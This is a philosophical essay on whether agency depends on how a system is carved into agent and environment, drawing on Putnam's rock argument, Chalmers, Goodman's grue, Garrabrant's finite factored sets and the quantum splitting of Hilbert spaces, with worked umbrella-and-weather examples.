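A finite-state automaton is a finite list of states with a rule for which state follows which. A simple one alternates between two states, A and B. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary physical system implements every automaton of this kind. Chalmers reconstructs the argument and replies to it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996).

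A rock in a cellar might be at 10 degrees on Monday and warm by one degree a day until Thursday. If $a$ is the physical state of being at 10 or 12 degrees, and $b$ the state of being at 11 or 13, the rock goes through $a, b, a, b$ over the four days, just as the automaton goes through A, B, A, B. If we group the temperatures differently, we can match any other four-step run. Putnam's general argument uses the rock's complete physical state instead of its temperature. He assumes that this state never repeats exactly, because signals from natural clocks keep reaching the rock, so we can cut its history into as many distinct pieces as we need.

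The argument relies on what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) calls the simple mapping account. On this account, a system performs a computation if we can match its states to the computation's states so that the changes correspond.

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle claims that the wall behind him is running the word processor Wordstar, because some pattern in its molecules' movements has the same structure as the program. He thinks a stricter definition of computation could probably block this result. His more basic claim is that a system computes only relative to an observer. Zeros and ones, unlike mass, are not physical features, and a voltage counts as a 1 only because somebody treats it as a 1. Endicott (2020), in *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity*, takes Searle to mean that people assign such properties to physical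 systems arbitrarily.

Something can depend on an observer without being arbitrary. Searle compares computers to chairs. Objects found in nature might have the shape of chairs, but they function as chairs only relative to people who use them that way. Being a chair is closer to being a weed than to being "it" in a game of tag, since calling a puddle a chair doesn't make it possible to sit on it. Searle's view leads to the conclusion that computation is a mere label only if we also accept the claim about the wall, that physics puts almost no limit on which programs we can assign to an object.

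We can apply the same argument to agents by labeling the rock's temperatures as actions. Suppose it rained on Monday and Thursday and was sunny on Tuesday and Wednesday. At the end of the week, we decide that 10 and 13 degrees mean "takes an umbrella" and that 11 and 12 degrees mean "leaves it at home".

| | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock's temperature | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
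| State of the automaton | A | B | A | B |
| Weather | rain | sun | sun | rain |
| "Action" | takes umbrella | leaves it | leaves it | takes umbrella |

With these labels, the rock took an umbrella exactly when it rained, like someone who checks the weather and wants to stay dry. If we swap the two labels, it behaved like someone who enjoys getting wet. This example goes further than the theorem that every deterministic system can be interpreted as having goals and beliefs, because that theorem takes the system's outputs as given, while here they depend on how we label the rock's states.

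An obvious objection is that we had to know the weather before we could choose the labels. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jack Copeland objects to Putnam's mappings for a similar reason. People use computers to find out things they do not already know, and nobody could use the rock for that. Petroncini adds, in a short forum post, that the voltages that count as bits in a processor are the same whichever program it runs, whereas the rock's labels depend on the computation we want to find in it. These are good reasons to distrust the labels, but the timing of the choice cannot be the only problem, because someone could have picked the same labels on Sunday by luck, and that would not make the rock any more of an agent.

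### What would have happened otherwise

Chalmers replies that an automaton's rules also cover states that never occurred. To implement a rule that P leads to Q, a system must be one that would go from a state labelled P to a state labelled Q, however it reached P. The rock fails this test. If somebody had lit a stove in the cellar on Tuesday, the rock might have gone from 11 degrees to 18, which has no label. And nothing in the rock corresponds to a rule that never came up during the week, such as a rule that C leads to D.

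The umbrella labels fail in the same way. They match the weather, but the rock does not respond to it. If Monday had been sunny, the rock would still have been at 10 degrees, which is labeled "taken an umbrella".

However, Chalmers found that he needed a further requirement, because without it any system with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that has no inputs. The clock reliably runs through an endless series of distinct states, and the dial stays wherever somebody sets it. We label the clock's states, with the dial at 1, as one run of the automaton. If some state C does not occur in that run, we label the clock's first state with the dial at 2 as C and continue from there. By repeating this, we can cover every state of the automaton, and every rule will hold whatever happens.

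Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs are too simple to describe a mind. An automaton with inputs is harder to imitate, because its next state depends on what it receives, while a clock does the same thing regardless. But a system with a dial and a record of all its inputs still implements every automaton that has the same outward behaviour. With these additions, a device that always prints 0 could also implement a program that tests whether each number is prime and then prints 0 either way.

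Chalmers therefore requires the automaton's state to have several components, each corresponding to a separate region of the physical system. Getting round this requirement would mean having every region record the system's entire previous state. With three regions, the records would triple in length at each step and be about $5\times10^{47}$ times as long after 100 steps. No realistic system could do this, though Chalmers admits that an ideal definition would exclude it even in principle.

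Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini propose a different remedy in *The Physical Signature of Computation* (2024; reviewed in Kersten 2026). They require the physical states to carry the same amount of information about the computation as the computational states they stand for. A system that records all its inputs presumably fails this test because its physical state carries information about the entire history of the computation, which the automaton's state usually does not.

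Not everyone accepts that unrealized possibilities matter. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a limited period every open system implements the *trace* of an automaton's run, meaning the states the automaton goes through on that occasion. This may seriously challenge theories of consciousness, since it is odd to think that what someone feels now could depend on events that never happen. It is less of a challenge to theories of agency, because having control means having other options with other results, and a trace contains no information about those.

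### A frame for the rock

A Cartesian frame might seem to meet Chalmers's requirement automatically, because it specifies a world for every pair of options, including pairs that never occur. The table of the rock's week is not enough to construct one. But *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* takes the set of possible worlds as given, and nothing in the definition of a frame requires anyone to check that a physical system really has the options in the rows. We can therefore write down two frames for the rock on Monday:

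$$R_1=\begin{array}{c|cc} & \text{rain} & \text{sun}\\ \hline 10^\circ & 10r & 10s\\ 11^\circ & 11r & 11s\end{array}\qquad R_2=\begin{array}{c|cc} & \text{rain} & \text{sun}\\ \hline 10^\circ & 10r & 10s\\ 11^\circ & 11r & 11s\\ 10^\circ\text{ if rain, else }11^\circ & 10r & 11s\\ 11^\circ\text{ if rain, else }10^\circ & 11r & 10s\end{array}$$

These have the same form as $C_1$ and $C_2$, the frames of the person who cannot see the weather and the person who can. In $R_2$ the rock observes whether it is raining. To tell whether $R_2$ describes the actual rock, we have to ask the kind of question Chalmers asks, which here is whether anything about the rock could make its temperature follow the weather. Nothing could, so we can reject $R_2$.

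$R_1$ is harder to reject. If someone warms the rock from 10 to 11 degrees, the weather won't change, so all four worlds are possible and the columns group them correctly. The rock in $R_1$ controls its own temperature only in the weak sense that Shah's atmosphere controls whether it traps sunlight. Chalmers's requirement therefore excludes a rock that observes the weather but still allows one that merely has two options.

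Chalmers accepts a similar result for computation, since every system implements an automaton with only one state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this view, that everything performs at least one computation, from the view that everything performs every computation. Only the second view would make it pointless to say which computation a system performs. Similarly, even if everything is an agent in some frame, we still learn something when we find out what a particular agent can do and observe.

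Chalmers allows that computation is relative to an observer in a weak sense. A brain implements many automata, and our purposes determine which one we mention, but not whether the brain implements it. If one computer ran two programs that were each sufficient for a mind, he would ascribe a mind to each pair of computer and automaton rather than to the computer alone. We could likewise ascribe agency to a system paired with a particular division into agent and environment. Whether a division describes the system correctly would then be a matter of fact, as an object's velocity is once we fix a reference frame. Which of the correct divisions deserves our attention would depend on our interests, as does which plants we call weeds. I think this is the most plausible way to understand the relativity of agency, and it leaves little room for treating "agent" as a mere label.

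### Green, grue and umbrellas

It is still unclear why "10 or 13 degrees" seems like a worse category than "above 11 degrees". Nelson Goodman raised the general problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He called a thing "grue" if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, yet we expect emeralds first examined after that date to be green, not blue.

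The objection that the definition of "grue" mentions a date would apply equally to "green" for someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", Goodman's term that swaps the two colours. She would define "green" as grue if examined before the date and otherwise bleen.

The umbrella frames have the same symmetry, since we can define matches in terms of umbrellas and weather, or umbrellas in terms of matches and weather, and the two definitions are equally long.

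Goodman's solution was to prefer words that people have often used to make predictions. On this view, the umbrella is preferable to the match because of our history, and a community with a different history might reasonably prefer the match. David Lewis, in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), held that some properties are more natural than others whatever language we speak, because the things that share them really resemble one another. The most natural are properties such as mass and charge, and others are natural to the extent that we can define them simply in terms of these. If Lewis is right, some carvings may use better categories than others regardless of anyone's interests.

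This would be a strong reply to the charge of arbitrariness, but it is hard to apply, because defining an umbrella or a match in terms of mass and charge would take an extremely long definition. Chalmers doubts that there is any objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could refute Putnam. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Godfrey-Smith requires only that the physical states we group together be similar to one another. That would exclude our labels for the rock, because 10 degrees is closer to 11 than to 13.

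But requiring similarity may exclude too much. Chalmers points out that a computer with virtual memory may store the same value in different places at different times. Garrabrant's example of one algorithm running on two computers is even harder to accommodate, since the two machines could be built quite differently. We could count their states as similar because they have the same effects, but then we would be relying on causal tests instead of similarity.

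### Agency as disregarded physics

In *Agency in Physics* (2020), the physicist Carlo Rovelli argues that calling something an agent essentially means ignoring some of the physical links between events. For example, when we say that compressing a gas warms it, we treat the compression as a free starting point. A person may have pushed a piston, or wind may have pushed the air down a mountainside. As long as we are describing only the gas, the person and the wind are both agents, because we ignore what made them act.

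Rovelli distinguishes several kinds of agent. A meteorite that hits the Moon is an *external* agent if we are studying only the Moon's surface. A computer that controls a door is an *internal* agent, because we could reconstruct how it works. A person who decides whether to open the door is an *independent* agent, because what goes on inside her is too complex for us to reconstruct.

The words "for us" make independent agency depend on the observer's abilities. Dennett's Martian, who can calculate the motion of every particle, would find no independent agents on Earth. Rovelli's classification also makes a person with firm principles an internal agent, like the chess computer, if her values are enough to account for her decision. This is odd because many people would say that such a decision is especially her own.

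Rovelli does not think agency is only a way of talking, because physics limits where choices can occur. In his model, a hot object occasionally touches one of $N$ cooler ones at random and passes some heat to it. For a while that one is warmer than the others, so there is a record of which one the hot object "chose". This produces $\log_2 N$ bits of information, and Rovelli argues that an increase in entropy has to pay for it:

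$$\log_2 N\ <\ \Delta S\ \approx\ \frac{C\,\mathcal{T}}{\tau}\cdot\frac{T_a-T_w}{T_w}$$

Here $C$ is the heat capacity of the hot object, $T_a$ is its temperature, and $T_w$ is the temperature of its surroundings. $\mathcal{T}$ is the average time between contacts, and $\tau$ is the much longer time the object takes to cool. We measure entropy in units where Boltzmann's constant is 1. If the temperatures are equal, the right-hand side is zero and no choice is possible.

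This physical constraint does not depend on anyone's interests, but it is weak. In this model, a hot enough rock that occasionally rolls against one of eight cold pebbles makes a three-bit choice. We can use the bound to identify where there can be no agents, but not to distinguish people from rocks.

### What picks out the first observer?

If agents exist only relative to observers, and observers are themselves agents, every observer seems to need another observer. Barandiaran and colleagues used this regress to argue that some systems must define their own boundaries.

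Searle raises a similar problem for the view that the brain is a computer. The user of an ordinary computer treats its voltages as symbols, but Searle asks of the brain, "And who is the user?" Dennett had suggested that we can explain an intelligent inner user by dividing its work among simpler and simpler users, down to switches that turn on and off. Searle answers that even a switch handles zeros and ones only if somebody treats its positions as zeros and ones.

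We can avoid the regress by denying that a frame needs a user. The passenger was moving at 31 metres per second relative to the track before anyone measured it, and Dennett's patterns exist whether or not anyone notices them. Anderson and Piccinini take a similar view of computation. As Kersten explains, their "robust" implementations need no user, and only "strong" ones must be usable by an agent for a computational purpose.

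This reply seems right for anything that is relative in the way velocity is. But if nobody has to select a carving, all carvings are equally available, including $R_1$. To say that people are agents in a sense that rocks are not, we need a standard for comparing carvings, and if that standard is somebody's interests, the regress returns. The reply also doesn't help if agency is like being a weed at every level, because nothing is a weed unless someone wants something.

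Another option is to accept the circle and argue that it is harmless. Two people can each treat the other as an agent, and a person can treat herself as one, so there is no need for an endless series of observers.

Rovelli discusses a similar circularity in how we think about time. The laws governing a collision between two balls are the same in both directions of time. We say that the collision changed the balls' later motion, and not their earlier motion, because we can affect the future but not the past. Our description of the balls therefore depends on our agency. But Rovelli thinks it would be a mistake to stop there, and he uses the growth of entropy to explain why our actions affect only the future.

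His circle is harmless because it rests on something outside it. Mutual recognition alone lacks that support. We could label the temperatures of two rocks as the judgment "the other one is an agent", and the rocks would then meet the standard of mutual recognition as well as two people do. Anyone who accepts the circle must add some fact that distinguishes the people from the rocks. Even entropy may not be entirely independent of us, since Rovelli defines it using the large-scale variables we can access. He leaves open whether the low entropy of the early universe is also a matter of perspective.

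The regress also ends if some agency is intrinsic, so that the first observer is an agent whether or not anyone describes her as one. Searle holds something like this about a person doing long division. She consciously follows the rules, and this explains what she writes down, whereas a calculator only behaves as if it were following them. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that even a bacterium is an agent in its own right.

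Anyone who takes this view has to give up the claim that all agency depends on a frame and say which systems have intrinsic agency. Searle's example suggests that it requires conscious intention, which would probably exclude the bacterium. Barandiaran and colleagues include the bacterium, but their test for which side is active still depends partly on how the modeller sorts the variables. Even if a person is an agent in her own right, what she controls could still depend on whether we count the stick in her hand as part of her.

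## Whether anything singles out one carving

If there are good reasons to prefer some carvings to others, we should be able to state them as tests. We can then check whether the tests agree and whether any of them singles out one carving. A test needs more than the pattern of options, because renaming the worlds can turn one frame into another. It might also use how often each world occurs, or what a body can do.

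### Finite factored sets

In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant (2021) starts with only a finite set of possible worlds and their probabilities, and tries to work out which features of the world are basic. Judea Pearl's theory of causation already lets researchers infer from statistics that some variables come before others, but somebody has to choose the variables first, and they may choose the wrong ones.

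A *finite factored set* is a finite set of worlds with one factorization of it. Each factor is a partition of the worlds, which we can think of as a question that sorts the worlds by its answer. The four umbrella worlds have three factorizations into two questions, plus a trivial one whose only question is "which world is it?". A set of eight worlds has 1,681 factorizations, and a set with a prime number of worlds has only the trivial one.

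The *history* of a question is the smallest set of factors that settles its answer. Two questions are *orthogonal* if their histories have no factor in common. One question comes *before* another if its history is contained in the other's and is smaller. Suppose the factors are the weather $R$ and whether the umbrella matches it, $M$. We need both to work out whether there is an umbrella, $U$, so

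$$h(R)=\{R\},\qquad h(M)=\{M\},\qquad h(U)=\{R,M\}.$$

Weather and match are orthogonal, and both come before the umbrella. If the factors were umbrella and weather, the match would come last.

Garrabrant proves that two questions are orthogonal exactly when they are independent in every probability distribution that makes the factors independent of one another. So if two variables are independent in a large amount of data, it is reasonable to guess that they are orthogonal.

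Sometimes one such guess is enough to infer an order. Suppose we know only that weather and match are orthogonal and that the match varies. Umbrella and match together determine the weather, so every factor in $h(R)$ is in $h(U)$ or $h(M)$. Weather and match are orthogonal, so none of these factors is in $h(M)$ and all of them are in $h(U)$. By the same reasoning, all of $h(M)$ is in $h(U)$, and $h(M)$ isn't empty because the match varies. So $h(U)$ strictly contains $h(R)$, which means the weather comes before the umbrella. Garrabrant gives this proof for two binary digits and whether they are equal. The proof still works if the world has hidden structure that the four observed worlds leave out.

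Garrabrant suggests that "before" can also mean "more basic", which would help with Goodman's problem about "green" and "grue". For example, a symbol might be 0 or 1 and blue or green, with separate random processes setting the digit and the colour. We could define "bleen" as "blue and 0, or green and 1". Digit and colour are independent, so they are basic, and "bleen" is derived from them. This gives us a reason to prefer the ordinary words, regardless of how often people have used them.

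In Filan's interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, Garrabrant describes the factors as a "preferred basis" for the possibilities. Even a unique preferred basis would not fully determine a carving, because a factored set with two factors is like a Cartesian frame that doesn't label which factor is the agent and which is the environment.

### Garrabrant's change of mind

When he wrote *Boundaries vs Frames* in 2022, Garrabrant no longer expected to find "the one true underlying factorization", because we may need several factorizations at once, with no finer one that combines them. He called this a major change in his views over the previous year.

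The right carving could depend on its purpose, as with two computers that run the same program. A technician who repairs them needs to treat their outputs as separate, because either machine could break and return a wrong answer. Someone who asks what would happen if the program returned a different answer has to change both outputs together. Only the technician's factorization includes worlds where the outputs differ.

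Garrabrant also says in a note on the post that finite factored sets cannot express the direction of entanglement. He presumably means, for example, whether a predictor's notes depend on an organism or the reverse. He changed his expectations but did not prove that a single underlying factorization is impossible, and the method may still find one in particular cases.

### Scoring the umbrella carvings

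The umbrella example is small enough to score by hand. The numbers here are only an illustration and do not come from Garrabrant's work. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and the person's umbrella matches the weather on 90% of days, whether it rains or not. She then has an umbrella on half of all days too. The information that umbrella and weather share is

$$I(U;R)=H(U)-H(U\mid R)\approx 1-0.47=0.53\text{ bits},$$

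where 0.47 bits is the uncertainty that remains about the umbrella once we know the weather. The match is independent of the weather, and here it is also independent of the umbrella, because its probability is 90% with an umbrella and without one.

The table gives the shared information for this case and two variations. A score of 0 means that the two factors are independent.

| Factors | Rain 50%, match 90% | Rain 20%, match 90% | Rain 50%, match 95% in rain and 85% in sun |
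|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella and weather | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Match and weather | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Umbrella and match | 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

If we require independence, we must reject the everyday carving into umbrella and weather in all three cases. When it rains on half of all days, the other two factorizations tie.

The theory of finite factored sets can't break this tie. Since the match is independent of the weather, the weather comes before the umbrella. But the match is also independent of the umbrella, so the same proof gives the opposite order. These can't both be true, so no finite factored set fits these independences. Garrabrant reports a similar problem for four equally likely worlds and calls it a major obstacle to one of his planned uses of the theory.

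In his interview with Filan, Garrabrant explains that probabilities such as one half produce coincidental independences, which his theory and Pearl's both assume do not occur. This assumption is reasonable for the weather, since nothing makes it rain on exactly half of all days. If it rains on 20% of days instead, the factorization into match and weather is the only one that fits. But suppose someone predicts a fair coin toss and is right 90% of the time. The tie between factorizations is then not a coincidence, because a fair coin lands heads half the time.

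In the last column, where she is a little more careful on rainy days, no two factors are independent. If we instead chose the pair that shares the least information, we would get umbrella and match. In that factorization, the weather would have been different if she had left her umbrella at home, so I don't think this test alone should decide which factorization we use.

A test of bodily control gives a different result. A factor passes if one movement of her arm can settle it, whatever the weather, and leave the other factor as it was. Taking the umbrella from its stand settles whether she has it and does not affect the weather. No single movement settles the match, because the right movement depends on the weather. If the factors are umbrella and match, taking the umbrella also changes the match. The test therefore favours the everyday carving in all three columns. It also identifies her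 side as the agent, since no movement of hers changes the weather. However, to apply the test we must already know whose arm to consider and what counts as one movement.

The tests give different results because the independence test identifies where differences come from, while the bodily control test identifies what the person can change as she stands at the door. The atmosphere determines the weather, and her habits determine how often her choice matches it. Whether she takes the umbrella depends on both.

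Garrabrant explains to Filan that when a later variable depends on an earlier one, the second factor is the extra randomness that goes into the later variable. In the umbrella example, this factor is the match, so we can read the match as her policy, either "take the umbrella exactly when it rains" or "take it exactly when it is sunny". Once she has seen the rain, taking the umbrella and matching the weather are the same act, so the two carvings differ only in what she can decide before she looks.

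We can't infer this reading from the frequencies alone. She may follow the sensible policy on 90% of days and the perverse one on 10%. Or she may follow the sensible policy on 80% of days, always take the umbrella on another 10%, and always leave it on the remaining 10%. In both cases she has an umbrella on 90% of rainy days and 10% of sunny ones.

We can describe both possibilities if each world also specifies what she would do in rain and what she would do in sun. This gives eight worlds and three factors: the weather, her response to rain and her response to sun. Umbrella and match are both derived from these factors, so we no longer have to choose which of them is basic. Garrabrant had hoped to find factorizations of this kind. But on any one day we see only one of her two responses, so we need some reason besides observation to believe in the other.

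Prediction does not settle the choice between umbrella and match either. Someone who already knows the weather can work out either record from the other. If the match rate is 90% in all weather, sending that person a hundred days of either record takes about 47 bits.

### Splitting a quantum system

Physicists have a similar problem. In quantum mechanics, a system's possible states form a vector space called its Hilbert space. To describe the system as made of parts, physicists write this space as a tensor product of smaller spaces, which is the quantum counterpart of a factorization. They can do this in many ways, and the space alone does not determine which one to use.

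Zanardi, Lidar and Lloyd, in *Quantum tensor product structures are observable-induced*, consider a system with four basic states, 00, 01, 10 and 11. The obvious parts are the two digits. But the system can also be in any of four combinations called Bell states:

$$|\Phi^{\pm}\rangle=\frac{|00\rangle\pm|11\rangle}{\sqrt2},\qquad |\Psi^{\pm}\rangle=\frac{|01\rangle\pm|10\rangle}{\sqrt2}$$

If the parts are the digits, the Bell states are *entangled*, meaning the whole system has a definite state but neither digit has one of its own. If the parts are instead the letter ($\Phi$ or $\Psi$) and the sign (plus or minus), each Bell state is one letter with one sign, so it is not entangled, but the state 00 is. The letter is the quantum version of the match, because $\Phi$ means the digits agree and $\Psi$ means they differ.

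Zanardi and colleagues argue that the operations available to an experimenter determine the correct split. She must be able to control each part without disturbing the others, and her operations on the parts must together generate every possible operation on the system. In some designs for quantum computers, for example, it is easier to control the interaction between two electrons than to control either electron alone, which favours the split into letter and sign. If she can switch interactions on and off, the split can change during the experiment.

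*Geometric Quantum Computation* (2025) restates the criterion, treating a split as more than a formal choice when an experimenter can carry out the operations on each part independently in the laboratory. This is close to the test of bodily control and has the same limitation, because it takes the experimenter and her abilities as given.

In *Locality from the Spectrum* (2017), Cotler, Penington and Ranard try to split a system into parts without referring to an experimenter. They start from the Hamiltonian, which determines the system's energy levels and how the system changes over time. The Hamiltonian looks different in different coordinates, and only its *spectrum*, the list of energy levels, stays the same. They ask whether the spectrum determines a *local* split, in which most parts do not interact directly with each other.

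Most spectra do not allow a local split at all. A system of ten two-state parts has $2^{10}=1024$ energy levels. If the parts interact only in pairs, the Hamiltonian has just

$$1+10\times3+\binom{10}{2}\times9=436$$

adjustable numbers, too few to produce most lists of 1,024 levels. But when a system does have a local split, Cotler and colleagues argue that it is almost always the only one. They prove that if one Hamiltonian in a given class has a unique local split, then almost all Hamiltonians in that class that allow such a split have a unique one. They then find an example numerically, for a chain of ten spins that follows the same rule all along its length. They expect the result to hold for larger systems but have not proved it.

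One exception is the Ising model, a chain of small magnets that interact with their neighbours. We can describe the chain by the direction of each magnet, or by a different set of variables that includes whether neighbouring magnets match. The interactions are local in both descriptions. Cotler and colleagues also point out that anyone looking for a natural split must first specify what would make it natural, and they choose locality.

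The physicists Sean Carroll and Ashmeet Singh hope to go further and recover three-dimensional space from the spectrum. In *3D-Space and the preferred basis cannot uniquely emerge from the quantum structure* (2021), Cristi Stoica objects that if one physically relevant local split exists, so do infinitely many physically different ones.

This does not contradict the uniqueness result, because Cotler and colleagues count two splits as the same if the Hamiltonian has the same form in both. For example, we can transform a local split by the system's evolution over an hour. The new parts are now in the states that the old parts will reach in an hour, but the Hamiltonian keeps its form, so the two splits count as the same.

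### Redrawing the agents

*Causality from the spectrum* (Kushwaha, Loizeau and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to agents. It defines an agent as a grouping of an input and an output within one global Hilbert space. A *process matrix* describes how several agents are connected without assuming that any acts before another.

Some process matrices allow results that are impossible if the agents act in a definite order. In one game, two players each guess the other's input. With a definite order, they both guess correctly at most half the time, but some process matrices allow up to about 57%. Kushwaha and colleagues show that dividing the Hilbert space into agents differently can turn some of these processes into ordinary ones, where one agent acts before the other. A new agent's input may be a mixture of one old agent's output and another's input, so this does not put the original agents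 in order.

An exact order is possible only if the number of times each eigenvalue of the process matrix occurs is a multiple of the number of states in the last agent's output. Suppose there are three inputs and three outputs with two states each, and each eigenvalue occurs exactly twice. Two agents can't be in order if the last one has two of the outputs, because together these have four states. But three agents with one input and one output each can be in order. The eigenvalues therefore constrain the division into agents without fixing the number of agents.

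The spectrum of a random matrix almost never meets this condition exactly, but in large systems it comes close. If the Hilbert space has dimension $D$, the average squared distance from a spectrum that does meet it is at most $2D/(D^2+1)$, or about 0.002 for $D=1024$. Kushwaha and colleagues call the resulting division into agents preferred because it makes a definite causal order possible, but again somebody has to choose that criterion.

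Grinbaum (2025), in *Agency under indefinite causality*, concludes that agency depends on perspective. Two observers, Alice and Bob, may both be agents in the global description even though Bob is not an agent from Alice's perspective. But an agent here is only a labelled collection of inputs and outputs, which need not have a will or be conscious, so a thermostat would qualify.

The physics supports the view that a fact can depend on how we divide a system without being a matter of opinion. It also suggests that, once we choose a criterion such as locality, a system's dynamics can reduce a huge number of divisions to one or two. But a local division gives us parts, and we would still have to decide which parts make up an agent. Dividing the world into atoms does not determine whether the stick is part of the person who holds it. Locality might also count against some of the agents that interest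 Garrabrant, since copies of a gene or an algorithm may be far apart.

### Different purposes, different carvings

A pluralist accepts that there may be no single carving that is best for every purpose. An umbrella maker who wants to know what people carry can divide the world into umbrella and weather. A friend who wants to help the person become less forgetful is better served by match and weather, because he is interested in her policy.

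Even the factorization into umbrella and match has a use. Suppose a colleague in a windowless office sees the person arrive with an umbrella and wants to know whether it is raining. If it rains on half of all days, she can infer from the umbrella and the 90% match rate that the probability of rain is 90%. For her, the weather is the derived variable, but she would be wrong to think that taking away the umbrella would stop the rain.

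Garrabrant's position in *Boundaries vs Frames* is pluralist in this sense, but he expects frames built around informational organisms to become more useful than others.

One objection is that pluralism makes the choice too easy, because we can invent a purpose for any carving. But a purpose does not guarantee that the carving will serve it. If it rains on only 20% of days, umbrella and match are no longer independent, and the probability of rain when the person arrives with an umbrella is

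$$\frac{0.2\times0.9}{0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.1}\approx0.69.$$

A colleague who still relies on the match rate alone will be too confident that it is raining.

A pluralist can also accept that a narrower question has a single answer. If we ask which processes keep a bacterium alive, the boundary that Barandiaran and colleagues describe may be the only good one. Some questions don't require choosing a boundary, such as those answered by Jiang's guarantees that hold wherever we draw it.

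Pluralists face a harder problem in combining conclusions from different carvings. In the umbrella example, we can convert between carvings because they all describe the same four worlds. In the example of the two computers, the technician's description includes worlds that the other excludes, so a conclusion that holds in every world of one description may be false in the other. If Garrabrant is right that some frames have no common refinement, we would need rules for moving between them.
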